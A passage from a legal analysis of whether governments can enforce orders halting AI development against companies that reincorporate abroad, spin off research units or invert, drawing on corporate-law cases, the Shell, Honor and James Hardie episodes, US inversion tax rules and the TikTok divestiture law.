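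The move settled less about Langdock's American ties than the publicity suggested. Langdock says that founders and employees based in Europe hold 80% of the shares. Steiger found that the three founders hold more than 75% directly and indirectly, but partly through trust companies, so the economic owners may be different people. Langdock still names the American firms General Catalyst and Y Combinator as its main investors, but it is unclear what happened to their stakes. The company still runs largely on American infrastructure and models.

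Langdock GmbH was German throughout under the incorporation test. A control test like the one in the Iran sanctions would have let the United States claim authority over it while Langdock Inc. owned it. To claim that authority now, the United States would have to identify an American who controls the company through the trusts.

### Whether a converted company is a new legal person

The International Law Commission takes the view that a company becomes a new legal person when it reincorporates abroad. If this were always true, a developer could argue that the State F company had never received the halt order.

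A company that reincorporates abroad can remain the same legal entity. Section 390 of Delaware's General Corporation Law provides that a company that leaves the state this way "shall be deemed to be the same entity" after the move. Delaware applies the same rule to foreign companies that arrive, and dates their existence from their original formation abroad. Singapore, which has accepted incoming companies since 2017, provides that registration there does not create a new legal entity, affect the company's obligations or disrupt legal proceedings against it. European Union law defines a cross-border conversion as one in which the company keeps its legal personality.

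The Commission's view still holds when a company dissolves in one country and its owners form a new one elsewhere. It also holds when a company merges into a foreign one, although the surviving company then inherits the old company's duties by statute.

A developer's lawyer might correctly point out that section 390 declares the two companies identical only for the purposes of Delaware law, which cannot bind State F or an international tribunal. This point does little for the developer when the laws of both the old and the new state treat the company as the same person, because international law takes companies as national law creates them and a tribunal would need a strong reason to disagree. The case is harder when Delaware law provides for continuity and State F's law does not, since the company would then be the same person in one country and a new one in the other.

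For diplomatic protection, the rule of continuous nationality requires a company to hold the claimant state's nationality from the injury to the claim. A company that converts in that period fails this requirement because its nationality has changed, whether or not it remains the same legal person. Legal personality does matter a great deal for the company's duties, because an order against a company ordinarily continues to bind it while it remains the same legal person.

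### States that control the exit

Delaware's Secretary of State checks the paperwork and collects the fees. Other governments have made companies ask permission to leave.

Until 1988, a company resident in the United Kingdom for tax purposes needed the Treasury's consent to become resident elsewhere. Daily Mail and General Trust, an investment holding company, applied in 1984 to move its central management to the Netherlands. It wanted to sell investments after the move and avoid British tax on the gains. The Treasury suggested that it sell some of them before moving. The company sued, arguing that its freedom of establishment under the European treaties included a right to leave without consent.

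The European Court of Justice held in *Daily Mail* (1988) that the treaties gave a British company no right to move its management abroad and remain a British company, since companies exist only because national law creates them. By then Parliament had replaced the requirement for Treasury consent with a duty to notify the tax authorities and arrange to pay what the company owed before leaving.

The companies in *Daily Mail* and *Cartesio* (2008) both wanted the equivalent of Move 2. Cartesio, a small Hungarian partnership, tried to move its seat to Italy while staying under Hungarian law, and the Hungarian court refused to register the change. The European Court of Justice held that Hungary could require Hungarian companies to keep their seat in Hungary. It added that, unless an overriding public interest justified the restriction, a state could not use that power to stop a company from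 converting into a company of another member state, for instance by requiring it to liquidate first. *Cartesio* did not involve such a conversion, so the court did not strictly need to address this point to decide the case.

In *Polbud* (2017), a Polish company converted into a Luxembourg company, and the Polish authorities refused to remove it from their register because it had not gone through liquidation. The court treated the company as free to move its registered office to Luxembourg without moving anything else, provided that Luxembourg accepted it. Poland could protect creditors and employees, but requiring every departing company to liquidate went too far, and Poland could not presume that every such move was an abuse. Inside the European Union, therefore, a company has a right to reincorporate in another member state (Move 1) but can be refused permission to move its headquarters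 (Move 2).

A company that moves its people abroad but keeps its old charter needs its home state's permission, while one that changes only its charter can rely on the treaties. This is an odd result for a home state that wants to keep control of a developer. It arises because the first company is asking to stay incorporated under its home state's law, and that state may set the terms.

Member states responded with Directive 2019/2121, which they had to write into national law by January 2023. A company converting within the Union now needs a certificate from the state it is leaving. Its shareholders must approve the move by a majority of between two-thirds and 90% of the votes, depending on national law, compared with a simple majority in Delaware. A court, notary or other authority then has three months to check the conversion, and up to three more if it has serious concerns about abuse.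 It must refuse the certificate if it finds that the move has an abusive or fraudulent purpose aimed at evading or circumventing European or national law, or a criminal purpose.

Suppose France ordered a developer to halt work and the developer applied a week later to become an Irish company. *Centros* and *Polbud* protect a company that wants a more convenient company law, but they give much less support to one that wants to resume work its government has just forbidden. The French authority would have good grounds to refuse a certificate for the conversion. The developer's best reply would be that the French order survives the conversion, so the move would not evade it. If the developer obtained the certificate on that basis, it could hardly tell a French court later that the order had lapsed.

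If the authority issues the certificate by mistake, the home state cannot undo the move, because no court may declare a completed conversion void. The home state can still impose criminal and other penalties. Creditors with earlier claims may sue the company in its old home state for two years after the conversion. The directive covers only moves between member states, so national law alone governs whether the same French developer may convert into a Singapore company.

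A 2026 proposal for an EU-wide company form, known as EU Inc., would make companies much easier to form. Its main features include online incorporation within 48 hours, a maximum cost of €100 and no minimum capital, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). None of these would remove the exit check on an existing company, but a developer could form a new European company within two days to receive its business, whereas the authorities might spend six months examining a conversion. EU–INC, the campaign behind the idea, argues in *Europe's Startup Moment* that founders should be free to choose where they register, and that without this choice the form would amount to 27 national regimes under one name. If founders got that choice, fewer would later need to convert and obtain an exit certificate.

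An American halt statute could include its own exit rule. Congress isn't bound by the European treaties, and a federal consent requirement would override section 390. The rule would be easier to enforce than an order against research abroad because it would apply in the United States before the company left. It would have a gap if State F registered the company without consent. Each government would then regard the developer as its own national, since it would still be a Delaware corporation under American law.

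### Moves that the home state wanted

Sometimes a home state wants its companies to leave. In April 1940, shortly before the German invasion, the Netherlands passed a law allowing companies to move their seats to its overseas territories. The electronics manufacturer Philips and the oil company Royal Dutch moved theirs to Curaçao in May. The transfers helped keep the companies' foreign assets out of German control and made it harder for the Allies to treat them as enemy companies.

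These companies stayed Dutch because Curaçao belonged to the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The move also did not protect the property they left behind. Philips's main factories remained in Eindhoven, where the occupiers put them under German supervision.

Delaware offers foreign companies a similar refuge. Under section 389 of the Delaware Code, a foreign company can submit its documents in advance, then move its domicile to Delaware with a single written message if war, occupation, expropriation or another listed emergency hits its home country. The company keeps its home country's company law while it is in Delaware, and Delaware's courts may not treat it as an enemy. To move back, it needs a certificate of consent from its home country's most senior diplomat in the United States.

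State F could copy this law and list a foreign halt order among the emergencies it covers. An American developer could then file its papers years ahead and transfer to State F overnight. Section 389 excludes any company whose home jurisdiction's law expressly prohibits the transfer, but State F could omit that condition.

### Shell and the Dutch climate case

In April 2019 the Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie and several other organisations sued Royal Dutch Shell in The Hague. On 26 May 2021 the district court ordered the company to cut its group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order took effect at once, even though Shell could appeal.

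In November 2021 Shell announced that it would move from the Netherlands to Britain. Shareholders approved the plan in December, and the company soon became Shell plc. Shell said it wanted a simpler share structure and easier share buybacks, and that the move would not affect the Dutch climate case against it. Critics suspected that the case was a motive, but Shell also had an obvious tax reason to leave, since the Netherlands taxed its dividends at source.

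The Shell case is a version of Move 2. The group's parent had been an English company since 2005, with its headquarters and tax residence in The Hague. It moved its top executives, board meetings and tax residence to Britain and stayed incorporated in England. It was the same legal person before and after the move, so there was no doubt about who had to obey the order.

The move did not release Shell from the case, which stayed in The Hague, where Shell pursued its appeal. On 12 November 2024 the appeal court set the order aside for reasons unrelated to where Shell had its headquarters. It held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but that the court could not determine a specific percentage for the cut. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025, and in May 2025 announced a second case to stop Shell from developing new oil and gas fields.

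Dutch jurisdiction is harder to establish in a suit filed after the move. In 2019 the Dutch courts had jurisdiction because Shell had its headquarters in the Netherlands. For a new claim against the British parent, they need another ground, such as harm in the Netherlands or a close connection with a claim against a Dutch subsidiary. Either ground is plausible in a climate case, but Shell can contest both.

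Enforcement in Britain also depends on when the case began. The Brexit withdrawal agreement keeps the old European rules on enforcing judgments for cases begun before the end of 2020. If the 2021 order had survived the appeal, Milieudefensie could have asked an English court to enforce it under those rules. A claimant seeking to enforce a judgment from a later case would have to rely on English common law or on the Hague Judgments Convention, which has applied between Britain and the European Union since July 2025. The convention covers only judgments that fit one of its listed grounds, and an order about investment decisions made in London fits them poorly.

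Shell's experience gives limited support to a home state that acts before a company moves. A Dutch civil court ordered Shell to meet a duty of care under Dutch civil law, which did not require proof that Shell was a Dutch national. A halt order that applies to a company because of its nationality is more open to challenge when that nationality changes.

### A halt order served before or after conversion

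The United States serves its halt order on the example company on 1 March. Suppose the order covers the company's work anywhere in the world and the penalty for breach is $10 million a day. On 10 March the company starts a training run at a branch in State F. On 9 April it converts under section 390 into a State F corporation, and the run continues.

By then the company has violated the order for 30 days and owes $300 million. The conversion does not affect that debt, because Section 390 preserves liabilities from before the transfer, including the personal liability of anyone involved. The company has also agreed to accept legal papers through Delaware's Secretary of State. Any case the government has already brought continues against the same company under its new name.

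The position from 9 April is less certain. The government would argue that the company came under a duty on 1 March, and that under section 390 its "debts, liabilities and duties" remain attached to it. The developer would reply that a continuing prohibition is different from a debt. Someone who gives up American citizenship still owes last year's taxes, but does not remain subject for life to every rule about what Americans may do abroad. On this argument, the order applied to the company abroad only because the company was American, and stopped applying there when it no longer was.

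The developer has a serious argument in international law, and Delaware cannot defeat it by statute. But an American court would probably still side with the government if Congress had provided that an order survives reincorporation. Even without such a provision, the court would be reluctant to let a company cancel an order by filing a certificate. The government's position is stronger still if the order itself forbids reincorporation, because the company then breached the order by converting while it was still American.

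A federal court's injunction binds a company's officers, employees and agents, and anyone else who knowingly acts with them, once they have notice of it. So the executives in San Francisco would risk contempt if they directed the training run, whatever the company's nationality. An official's order does not automatically have this effect, so a halt statute should give it that effect.

Now suppose the company converts first and the United States issues its order on 15 April. The company had no duty to halt while it was a Delaware corporation, and its agreement to accept papers through the Secretary of State covers only obligations from that period. Officials can still hand the order to an executive in San Francisco, and it still binds the work in California. To reach the training run in State F, they need a seat or control test in the statute, or an argument based on effects or national security.

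| | Order served before conversion | Order issued after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Work in California | Bound | Bound |
| Penalties for work in State F before conversion | Survive | None under this order |
| Work in State F after conversion | Bound if American courts treat the order as surviving, though State F may object | Bound only on a ground other than incorporation |
| Service through Delaware's Secretary of State | Available | Not available |

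A developer that plans ahead could convert while officials were still drafting the order, provided it had written consents from its main investors and State F was willing. A home state could prevent much of this by requiring large developers to give notice, say 60 days, before they reincorporate abroad, and by starting the duty to halt when the government announces an order rather than when it serves one.

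If the company had merged into a State F company instead, the survivor would have inherited the $300 million debt and any pending case. Because the survivor is a different legal person, it would have a slightly better argument that the order did not bind it. But in *Regal Knitwear* (1945), the Supreme Court accepted that an order against one company can reach a successor that serves as a means of evading it. Under a new parent, the Delaware corporation that received the order would still exist and have to obey it, so the government would hardly need that precedent.

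## Spinning off a foreign company

In Move 3, the Delaware company remains American and bound by the halt order, but its research unit now belongs to a State F company that has never been American. This new company never owed the duty to halt, whereas a company that converts did, and the dispute is whether that duty follows it abroad. To stop the research, the United States must show either that the new company is American through its owners or that someone bound by the order is taking part in the work.

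The Delaware company itself carries out the handover, so if the order forbids it to transfer models, code or staff, the spin-off breaches the order from the start. If the order only requires the company to stop its development work, the outcome depends on what still connects the two companies.

### The links between the two companies

A parent that gives up most of the shares in a new company can still keep a good deal of influence over it. The parent might appoint three of the seven directors and have a veto over the budget. It might license its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and code instead of selling them, so it can limit what the new company does with them. The parent might also keep some researchers on its own payroll and lend the new company money to rent computing power.

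The parent might also keep a right to buy the company back. This could be the most valuable link for a developer under a halt order, because the developer could wait until the order ended and then acquire the finished research. Exercising an option on 2% of the shares would raise the Delaware company's stake from 49% to 51%.

| Link | Test of 50% of the shares | Iran sanctions rules |
|---|---|---|
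| Shares | Counted | Counted, by vote or value |
| Board seats | Missed | Counted if they are a majority |
| Licence to weights and code | Missed | Only as evidence of control by other means |
| Shared staff | Missed | Only as evidence of control by other means |
| Loans | Missed | Only as evidence of control by other means |
| Right to buy the company back | Usually missed until the parent uses it | Only as evidence of control by other means |

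Other areas of American law count more than shares already held. For some purposes, the tax code treats a person with an option to buy shares as already owning them. Accounting standards changed after the collapse of Enron, which had kept debt in companies it did not formally own. A company must now include another business in its accounts if it directs the activities that matter most to that business's results and stands to take a significant part of the losses or gains. A halt statute could use both rules. The accounting test would be slower to apply than a percentage test, but it would cover a laboratory that the Delaware company funds and directs without owning half of it.

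A licence gives the parent only weak control over the new company. Once the new company has a copy of the weights, the parent can end the licence but can't delete the copy. It would have to sue, probably in State F, to have the copy deleted.

### Counting the American interests

The Delaware company's 49% stake is below a 50% threshold, but its American shareholders directly hold 70% of the other 51%, or 35.7%, which brings the American total to 84.7%.

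That figure counts the whole 49% as American because the Delaware company is American, although the Gulf fund and other foreigners own part of it. A stricter method divides the 49% among the Delaware company's owners. Americans then hold 70% of the 49%, or 34.3%, which brings their total to 70%, the same as their share of the old company.

Now suppose that State F investors buy the 51% instead.

| Method of counting | Existing shareholders receive the 51% | State F investors buy the 51% |
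|---|---|---|
| Delaware company alone | 49% | 49% |
| All US holders, with the Delaware company counted as American | 84.7% | 49% |
| Ultimate US owners only | 70% | 34.3% |

The sale takes American ownership of the new company below 50% by every method, so a statute that adds American holdings together would cover the original spin-off but not the sale. If Congress wants officials to look through intermediate companies, it should write that into the statute. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that, under the statute on foreign states' immunity, a foreign state did not own a majority of a company's shares when it held them through another company.

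Control depends on more than the percentage of shares held. If the 51% is spread among many investors and more than 2% of all the shares go unvoted, the Delaware company's 49% is a majority of the votes cast. It could then choose the board, and the Iran rules might cover the new company despite the sale. If a single State F investor held the 51%, it could always outvote the Delaware company. The government would then have to argue that the Delaware company kept control through the licence, the staff and the loans, and the investor would have a good answer if it had really replaced the management.

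A developer that sells to such an investor gives up control of its research and most of the profit. A government should be suspicious if the price is low, if the Delaware company has lent the buyer the money, or if it has the right to buy back cheaply what it sold.

### What the Delaware company does itself

The government may not need to show that the new company is American, because the halt order binds the Delaware company, which can violate the order by its own acts.

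The Supreme Court distinguished between owning a subsidiary and operating its plant in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). A chemical plant in Michigan had polluted the ground, and the government wanted the former parent of the company that ran it to help pay for the clean-up. The court held that owning and supervising a subsidiary in the ordinary way did not make the parent liable, but that the parent would be directly liable under the pollution statute if it had itself operated the plant.

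Courts presume that directors who sit on both boards act for the subsidiary when they do its business, so the shared directors did not settle the matter. The court focused more on a manager who worked only for the parent and had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. It sent the case back for the lower courts to examine his role.

Under a similar halt statute, a research chief in San Francisco with no post at the State F company should not be choosing its training runs. If the same person also sat on the State F board, the government would have to overcome the presumption, and would want internal messages showing whose interests the person served. *Bestfoods* interpreted a statute that made operators liable, so Congress would have to make a halt order cover anyone who carries out, directs or supplies forbidden work. If breach were a crime, prosecutors could also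 use the general federal rule that anyone who wilfully causes someone else to do a criminal act is punishable as if they had done it themselves.

### Bans on helping a foreign company

American sanctions often forbid helping with a prohibited deal as well as making one. Under the Iran rules, a US person may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that would be illegal for a US person. The rules also treat it as facilitation when an American company changes its approval process so that a foreign affiliate can accept Iranian business that previously needed American consent. A comparable ban in a halt statute would cover much of Move 3, including loans, seconded staff and code updates.

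US sanctions law can also apply to the foreign company if it causes an American person or company to break the rules. In 2017 CSE Global, a Singapore company, and its subsidiary CSE TransTel agreed to pay about $12 million to settle such a case. TransTel had paid suppliers on Iranian projects in US dollars, and the payments passed through American banks that did not know their purpose. The Treasury's case was that TransTel had caused the banks to violate sanctions, so TransTel did not have to be American.

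All these bans apply only when there is an American participant. They would do little against a new company that received a full copy of the weights before the order, hired only foreigners and rented foreign computing power. They would work better against an ordinary spin-off, which usually depends on its former parent for a year or two while it builds its own systems.

### When American courts lift the veil

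The government could also ask a court to lift the corporate veil and treat the new company's work as the Delaware company's own. National courts sometimes do this to stop evasion, as the International Court of Justice noted, but American courts require a lot of proof.

New York courts ask whether the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that domination to commit a fraud or wrong against the plaintiff. California courts ask whether there is such a unity of interest and ownership that the owner and the company no longer have separate personalities, and whether treating them as separate would produce an unfair result. Delaware courts require fraud or a similar injustice in the use of the corporate form itself. A Delaware judge wrote in 1999 that the company must in effect be a sham that exists only as a vehicle for fraud.

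*Fletcher v. Atex* (1995) shows how demanding this is. People who said that Atex keyboards had injured them sued Kodak, which owned all of Atex. Kodak managed Atex's cash, approved its major spending and shared directors with it. A federal appeals court, applying Delaware law, held that this was typical of a parent and its subsidiary, and dismissed the claims against Kodak. The Delaware company in Move 3 would own less than half of the new company, a smaller stake than Kodak had in Atex.

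The government's best precedent is *Anderson v. Abbott* (1944). At the time, federal law made shareholders in a failed national bank pay extra towards its debts. Shareholders in a Kentucky bank had exchanged their shares for shares in a holding company, which could not pay when the bank failed. The Supreme Court made the holding company's shareholders pay, although it accepted that they had acted in good faith. It said that people may not use a company to defeat a legislative policy, even unintentionally. A government lawyer would argue that a halt order is a legislative policy of the same kind.

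Choice of law is a further obstacle. American courts often decide whether to lift a company's veil under the law of the place where it incorporated, which here is State F. A federal court might apply a federal rule to protect a federal statute, but the Supreme Court left that question open in *Bestfoods*.

A laboratory with its own managers, money and outside shareholders is hardly a sham, so the government would probably fail to lift the corporate veil unless it could prove that the Delaware company made the laboratory's decisions. That evidence would usually also show that the Delaware company had itself broken the order, which is easier to establish, so lifting the veil works better as a secondary argument.

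### Huawei's sale of Honor

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei's Honor phones depended on American chips and Google's software. On 17 November 2020 Huawei's *Statement* (2020) announced the sale of the whole Honor business to a new company, Shenzhen Zhixin. Huawei would hold no shares in the new company and have no role in managing it.

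Huawei said that more than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers had proposed the purchase. *Huawei, HONOR, and China's Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that two investors linked to Shenzhen's city government had formed the buyer in September. Three more investors, some of them privately backed, joined on the day the purchase was announced. One state-owned firm held between 0.1% and 0.25% of three of the buyer's investors but was the managing partner of two of them, a role that a test based on the size of a holding would have missed.

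The president of Huawei's Honor business became the new company's chief executive, and other executives and engineers reportedly followed. American firms soon began selling to Honor, and Qualcomm supplied technology for three of its new phones. In August 2021 more than a dozen Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Honor too, calling the sale "export control evasion". Three senators repeated the request in an October letter, emphasising the shared staff and the city government's ownership (Office of Senator Rubio, 2021).

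The Washington Post's *Former Huawei smartphone unit faces a blacklist* (2021) reported that staff at the Pentagon and the Energy Department supported blacklisting Honor, while those at Commerce and State opposed it. The dispute went up to the agencies' political appointees. One analyst thought Honor should be blacklisted simply because it had belonged to a "well-investigated bad actor". Others wanted evidence that Honor was passing chips to Huawei or that Huawei was paying for Honor's purchases. One doubted that phones, which Honor was not selling in the United States, were a security threat at all.

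The restrictions do not appear to have applied to Honor after Huawei sold it. Gizchina's *Honor* reports that the company launched a phone in June 2026 with one of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chips. The critics were right that Huawei sold Honor to escape the restrictions, since Huawei itself attributed the sale to a shortage of components. But the restrictions were meant to deny technology to Huawei, and a business that Huawei no longer owned or ran could buy chips without defeating that aim. A halt order is meant to stop the research itself, so a change of owner would not remove the reason for it. The staff and code that moved to the new company would matter much more than they did for Honor.

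Huawei's earlier sale of Skycom, its affiliate in Iran, was different because, according to the US Justice Department, Huawei controlled the buyer. The department alleged in 2019 that Huawei had told its banks it had sold its interest, when in reality "Huawei sold Skycom to itself". In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, among other charges, according to Freifeld (2026), in *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*. Huawei is to appeal. If a developer sold a 51% stake to a buyer that turned out to be its own nominee, its statements to banks and officials about the sale could themselves be crimes.

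### James Hardie's asbestos companies

James Hardie, an Australian building-materials group, made asbestos products until 1987 through subsidiaries now called Amaca and Amaba. Asbestos diseases can take 40 years to appear, so the two companies would owe compensation for decades. In February 2001 the group gave both companies to a new foundation, with assets it valued at A$293 million, and announced that these assets would meet all legitimate claims.

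In October 2001 a Dutch company became the group's parent, with the approval of a court in New South Wales. The old Australian parent could still call on the Dutch company for up to A$1.9 billion, because the Dutch company held partly paid shares in the old parent. In March 2003 the two companies cancelled those shares. The group then passed the old parent, which had net assets of about A$20 million, to another foundation.

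The foundation soon ran short of money, and the New South Wales government set up an inquiry under the barrister David Jackson. In *Report of the Special Commission of Inquiry*, Jackson (2004) put the liabilities at no less than A$1.5 billion and expected the money to run out in the first half of 2007. The group's forecast assumed that the foundation's investments would earn 11.7% a year for 50 years. Jackson thought management had chosen that rate simply to produce a surplus, and found the public announcement seriously misleading.

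Yet Jackson also found that the old parent had no legal duty to give the foundation more. Lifting the corporate veil would be difficult, and so would suing abroad. The Australian Parliamentary Library's *In the shadow of the corporate veil* (2004) noted that Australia had no agreement with the Netherlands on enforcing judgments, and quoted a government spokesman who expected the alternatives to take many years. Lawyers assisting the inquiry suggested changing the law to make the group's top company pay for deaths and injuries caused by its subsidiaries, but the Law Council of Australia opposed the change.

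The group faced more risk from politics than from existing law. According to Jackson, the group knew in 2001 that governments might legislate to make its other companies liable if people thought the foundation was underfunded. During the inquiry it admitted the shortfall and offered to pay, though it said it had no duty to. Construction unions in Victoria banned its products. New South Wales passed the inquiry's records to the corporate regulator, and its premier sent Jackson's report to the American securities regulator.

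In December 2004 the Dutch parent signed a non-binding agreement to pay into a compensation fund for at least 40 years. While lawyers negotiated the final terms, New South Wales legislated to keep the former subsidiaries in place. The *James Hardie Former Subsidiaries (Special Provisions) Bill*, which the attorney general presented (NSW Legislative Assembly Hansard, 2005), barred the subsidiaries from moving their registered offices out of the state without a minister's approval and barred their owners from transferring the shares. The minister could reverse a transfer that broke this rule.

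The parties signed the binding agreement on 1 December 2005. The World Socialist Web Site (2005), a partisan critic of the company, reported that James Hardie signed only after the state threatened a law giving victims access to the A$1.9 billion. The parent has since changed nationality again and is now an Irish company, but the agreement still applies, and KPMG (2026) values the asbestos liabilities under an amended version of it. In 2012 Australia's highest court upheld findings that seven former directors had breached their duties by approving the misleading announcement.

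James Hardie moved its profitable business abroad and left its liabilities with companies that could not pay them. Move 3 does the reverse, keeping the main business at home and sending the forbidden research abroad, so the United States would start from a stronger position than New South Wales did. The Delaware company would still have its California offices and American customers, and Congress could make it pay penalties for the new company's work for as long as it kept any stake, licence or buy-back right. That threat might persuade the Delaware company to withdraw its support, but it would have much less effect on a laboratory that State F investors owned and that no longer needed anything from the Delaware company.

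## Laws that treat a departed company as still domestic

A legislature can define "domestic" in a particular statute to include a company that has already left, even if the company is foreign under the incorporation, seat or control test. The United States has done this in tax law since 2004, and a halt statute could use much of the same method.

### The American rule on inversions

In an inversion, an American business gets a new foreign parent but keeps largely the same owners. By the early 2000s, enough companies had done this to save tax that the leading Democrat and Republican on the Senate Finance Committee both questioned its morality, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Congress responded with section 7874 of the Internal Revenue Code, titled *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*.

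American tax law ordinarily uses the incorporation test. Section 7874 overrides it for a foreign company that meets all of these conditions:

- It has acquired substantially all the property of an American company, directly or indirectly.
- The American company's former shareholders hold at least 80% of the foreign company, by vote or value, because of the shares they used to own.
- The foreign company's group does not have substantial business in the country where it incorporated, compared with its business worldwide.

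Such a company counts as American for federal tax and remains foreign for other purposes. If the former shareholders hold at least 60% but less than 80%, the company is foreign for tax too, but for ten years the American business under it must pay tax on licence fees from foreign affiliates and on any gain from transferring assets in the deal or to those affiliates afterwards. It cannot use losses to reduce that income. Below 60%, the section does not apply.

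The exception for substantial business was vague until the Internal Revenue Service issued new regulations in June 2012 (*IRS Issues Regs. on Sec. 7874 Expatriated Entities*, The Tax Adviser, 2012). The regulations require at least 25% of the group's employees, payroll, assets and income to be in the new country.

After Move 1, the example company's old shareholders hold 100% of the State F company, so it stays American for tax. It cannot use the exception, which requires at least 1,000 of its 4,000 employees (25%) to work in State F. Because 3,200 are in California, at most 800 (20%) could work there.

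To bring its old shareholders' stake below 80%, the developer would have to merge with a foreign company worth more than $75 billion and pay for it in shares. If the partner were worth $100 billion, the old shareholders would keep 75%, and the company would count as foreign but be liable to the penalty. If the partner were worth about $245 billion, they would keep 55%, and the rule would not apply. Few companies are that large, and the partner's shareholders would end up with 45% of the business.

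Section 7874 counts the former shareholders whatever their nationality, so the Gulf fund's 20% helps keep the company American just as a Californian's shares would. Officials therefore don't have to prove which of thousands of holders are American, which is the hardest part of the control test. They mostly need to know how many shares in the new company went to the old company's shareholders, and they can find that in the merger agreement.

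### How companies got below the lines

Once the percentages were fixed, advisers designed deals around them. The simplest method was to find a real foreign partner of the right size. If the partner was slightly too small, the American company could shrink itself first. With a $70 billion partner, the example company's shareholders would hold 81% of the merged company. If the example company first paid them a special dividend of $30 billion, they would hold just over 79%, and the merged company would count as foreign.

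The statute gave the Treasury wide power to respond, including by counting options as shares or refusing to count issued shares. *Inversion Regs Define Business Activity and Inversion Gain* lists rules that disregard some distributions to shareholders, which deals with the special dividend. It also lists rules that disregard some shares issued when the new parent is in a third country.

Pfizer's planned merger with Allergan, an Irish company, is the best-known deal these rules have stopped. Pfizer's shareholders were to hold about 56% of the merged company, below both thresholds. But Allergan had grown large partly by buying American companies, and in April 2016 the Treasury announced that, when calculating that percentage, it would ignore shares a foreign company had issued for such purchases in the previous three years. Pfizer abandoned the deal within days.

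### Whether the rule reduced inversions

Inversions came in waves, in 1996–2002, in 2007–2009 and again until 2015, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Tax inversion deals saved U.S. companies $45 million on average*. The 2004 statute therefore did not stop them, but it did eliminate the tax savings from the easiest kind, in which the new parent has little more than an address abroad.

There is better evidence that the Treasury's later rules reduced inversions. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* calls them an important factor in the decline of inversions by merger. It notes that AbbVie and Chiquita cancelled their plans after the 2014 rules, although Burger King and others went ahead. Chiquita is a weaker example than AbbVie or Pfizer because its shareholders voted the merger down while they had a rival offer for the company.

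The cut in the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which Tax Notes' *CRS Summarizes Tax Issues Surrounding Inversions* also mentions, cannot have caused the fall in inversions, because Congress passed it in December 2017, after the last wave had ended. It may well explain why inversions did not come back. Three months before the cut, the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) still projected more of them.

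A tax rule can take away what a company gains by leaving, which a halt order could not do. The Congressional Budget Office found that companies which inverted in the two decades before 2014 cut their worldwide tax expense by an average of $45 million. Without that saving, a company loses most of its reason to move. A developer that leaves to finish a training run still gets the finished model, even if American law treats the company as domestic. The law only makes the work illegal, and the developer may think the model is worth the penalty.

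Congress also used measures beyond the definition. The Congressional Research Service (2016) describes an excise tax on corporate insiders who benefit from an inversion, and points to separate rules on federal contracts with inverted companies. A halt statute could likewise personally penalize executives who arrange a forbidden move and exclude the company from government work. Executives with homes in California might take a personal fine more seriously than one on the company.

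### The 20% line in the law on foreign apps

The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 has a much lower ownership threshold. Congress wrote it to force ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. Under the act, the foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

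Under the Act, a company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it is organised, headquartered or domiciled in a foreign adversary country, or has its principal place of business there. A company also qualifies if people or companies from those countries together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is subject to their direction. The Act combines all the general tests, and meeting any one of them is enough. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee wrongly describes the 20% as a minimum American stake.

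The Act also names ByteDance and TikTok and covers successors under adversary control, so ByteDance could not avoid the law by changing its name or charter. A federal appeals court rejected TikTok's argument that naming it was an unconstitutional punishment by statute.

Besides a sale of shares, the Act requires the President to find that the sale rules out any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. A halt statute could impose the same condition on a developer and its spin-off. The Act allowed the President only one extension of up to 90 days, but by the House committee's count President Trump gave four. The deal that followed left ByteDance with 19.9% of the new American venture, just under the Act's 20% threshold.

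If a halt statute treated any company with an American stake of at least 20% as American, the example company could escape by issuing new shares to foreigners only if it issued more than 250 for every 100 it has now. The statute would also cover the new company in Move 3, even if State F investors bought 51% of it, because the Delaware company would still hold 49%.

But a 20% threshold covers far too many companies. Americans together own a fifth of many large European and Asian companies that have never been American in any other way. If the Gulf state passed the same law, it could claim the example company today, because its fund holds exactly 20%. The threshold is easier to defend in the 2024 Act because the ban applies to app stores and hosting services operating within American borders, not to what ByteDance does in Beijing.

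### China's listing rules and Shein

China has a test that depends much less on ownership. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023) require Chinese businesses to file with the commission when they sell shares abroad, even through a foreign company. Officials had complained that some businesses were listing overseas to avoid supervision.

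Under Article 15, a foreign company's share sale counts as Chinese if the company meets two conditions. First, companies registered in China must account for more than 50% of any one of the group's revenue, profit, total assets or net assets. Second, the main business activities or premises must be in China, or most of the senior managers must be Chinese citizens or live in China. The commission is to judge by substance over form.

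The fashion retailer Shein tested how far such laws reach. Sky Xu founded it in China in 2012, and it moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2021 or 2022. Its listed parent is a Cayman Islands company. SHEIN's *Post Hearing Information Pack* reports $41.8 billion of revenue in 2025 from about 160 markets. The parent is not Chinese under the incorporation test, and a court applying the seat test might well place it in Singapore.

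Shein nevertheless needed Beijing's approval to list. AsiaOne's *Shein finally wins China's approval for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that Britain's financial regulator approved a draft prospectus for a London listing, but the Chinese commission withheld its approval, which effectively blocked the sale. Caixin's *Shein Secures Beijing Approval for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reports that Shein then filed for a Hong Kong listing through its domestic operating entity, and the commission cleared it on 10 July 2026. Shein began trading there on 1 September and raised about $1.7 billion, according to ABC News' *Fast-fashion giant Shein's shares fall after Hong Kong trading debut* (2026).

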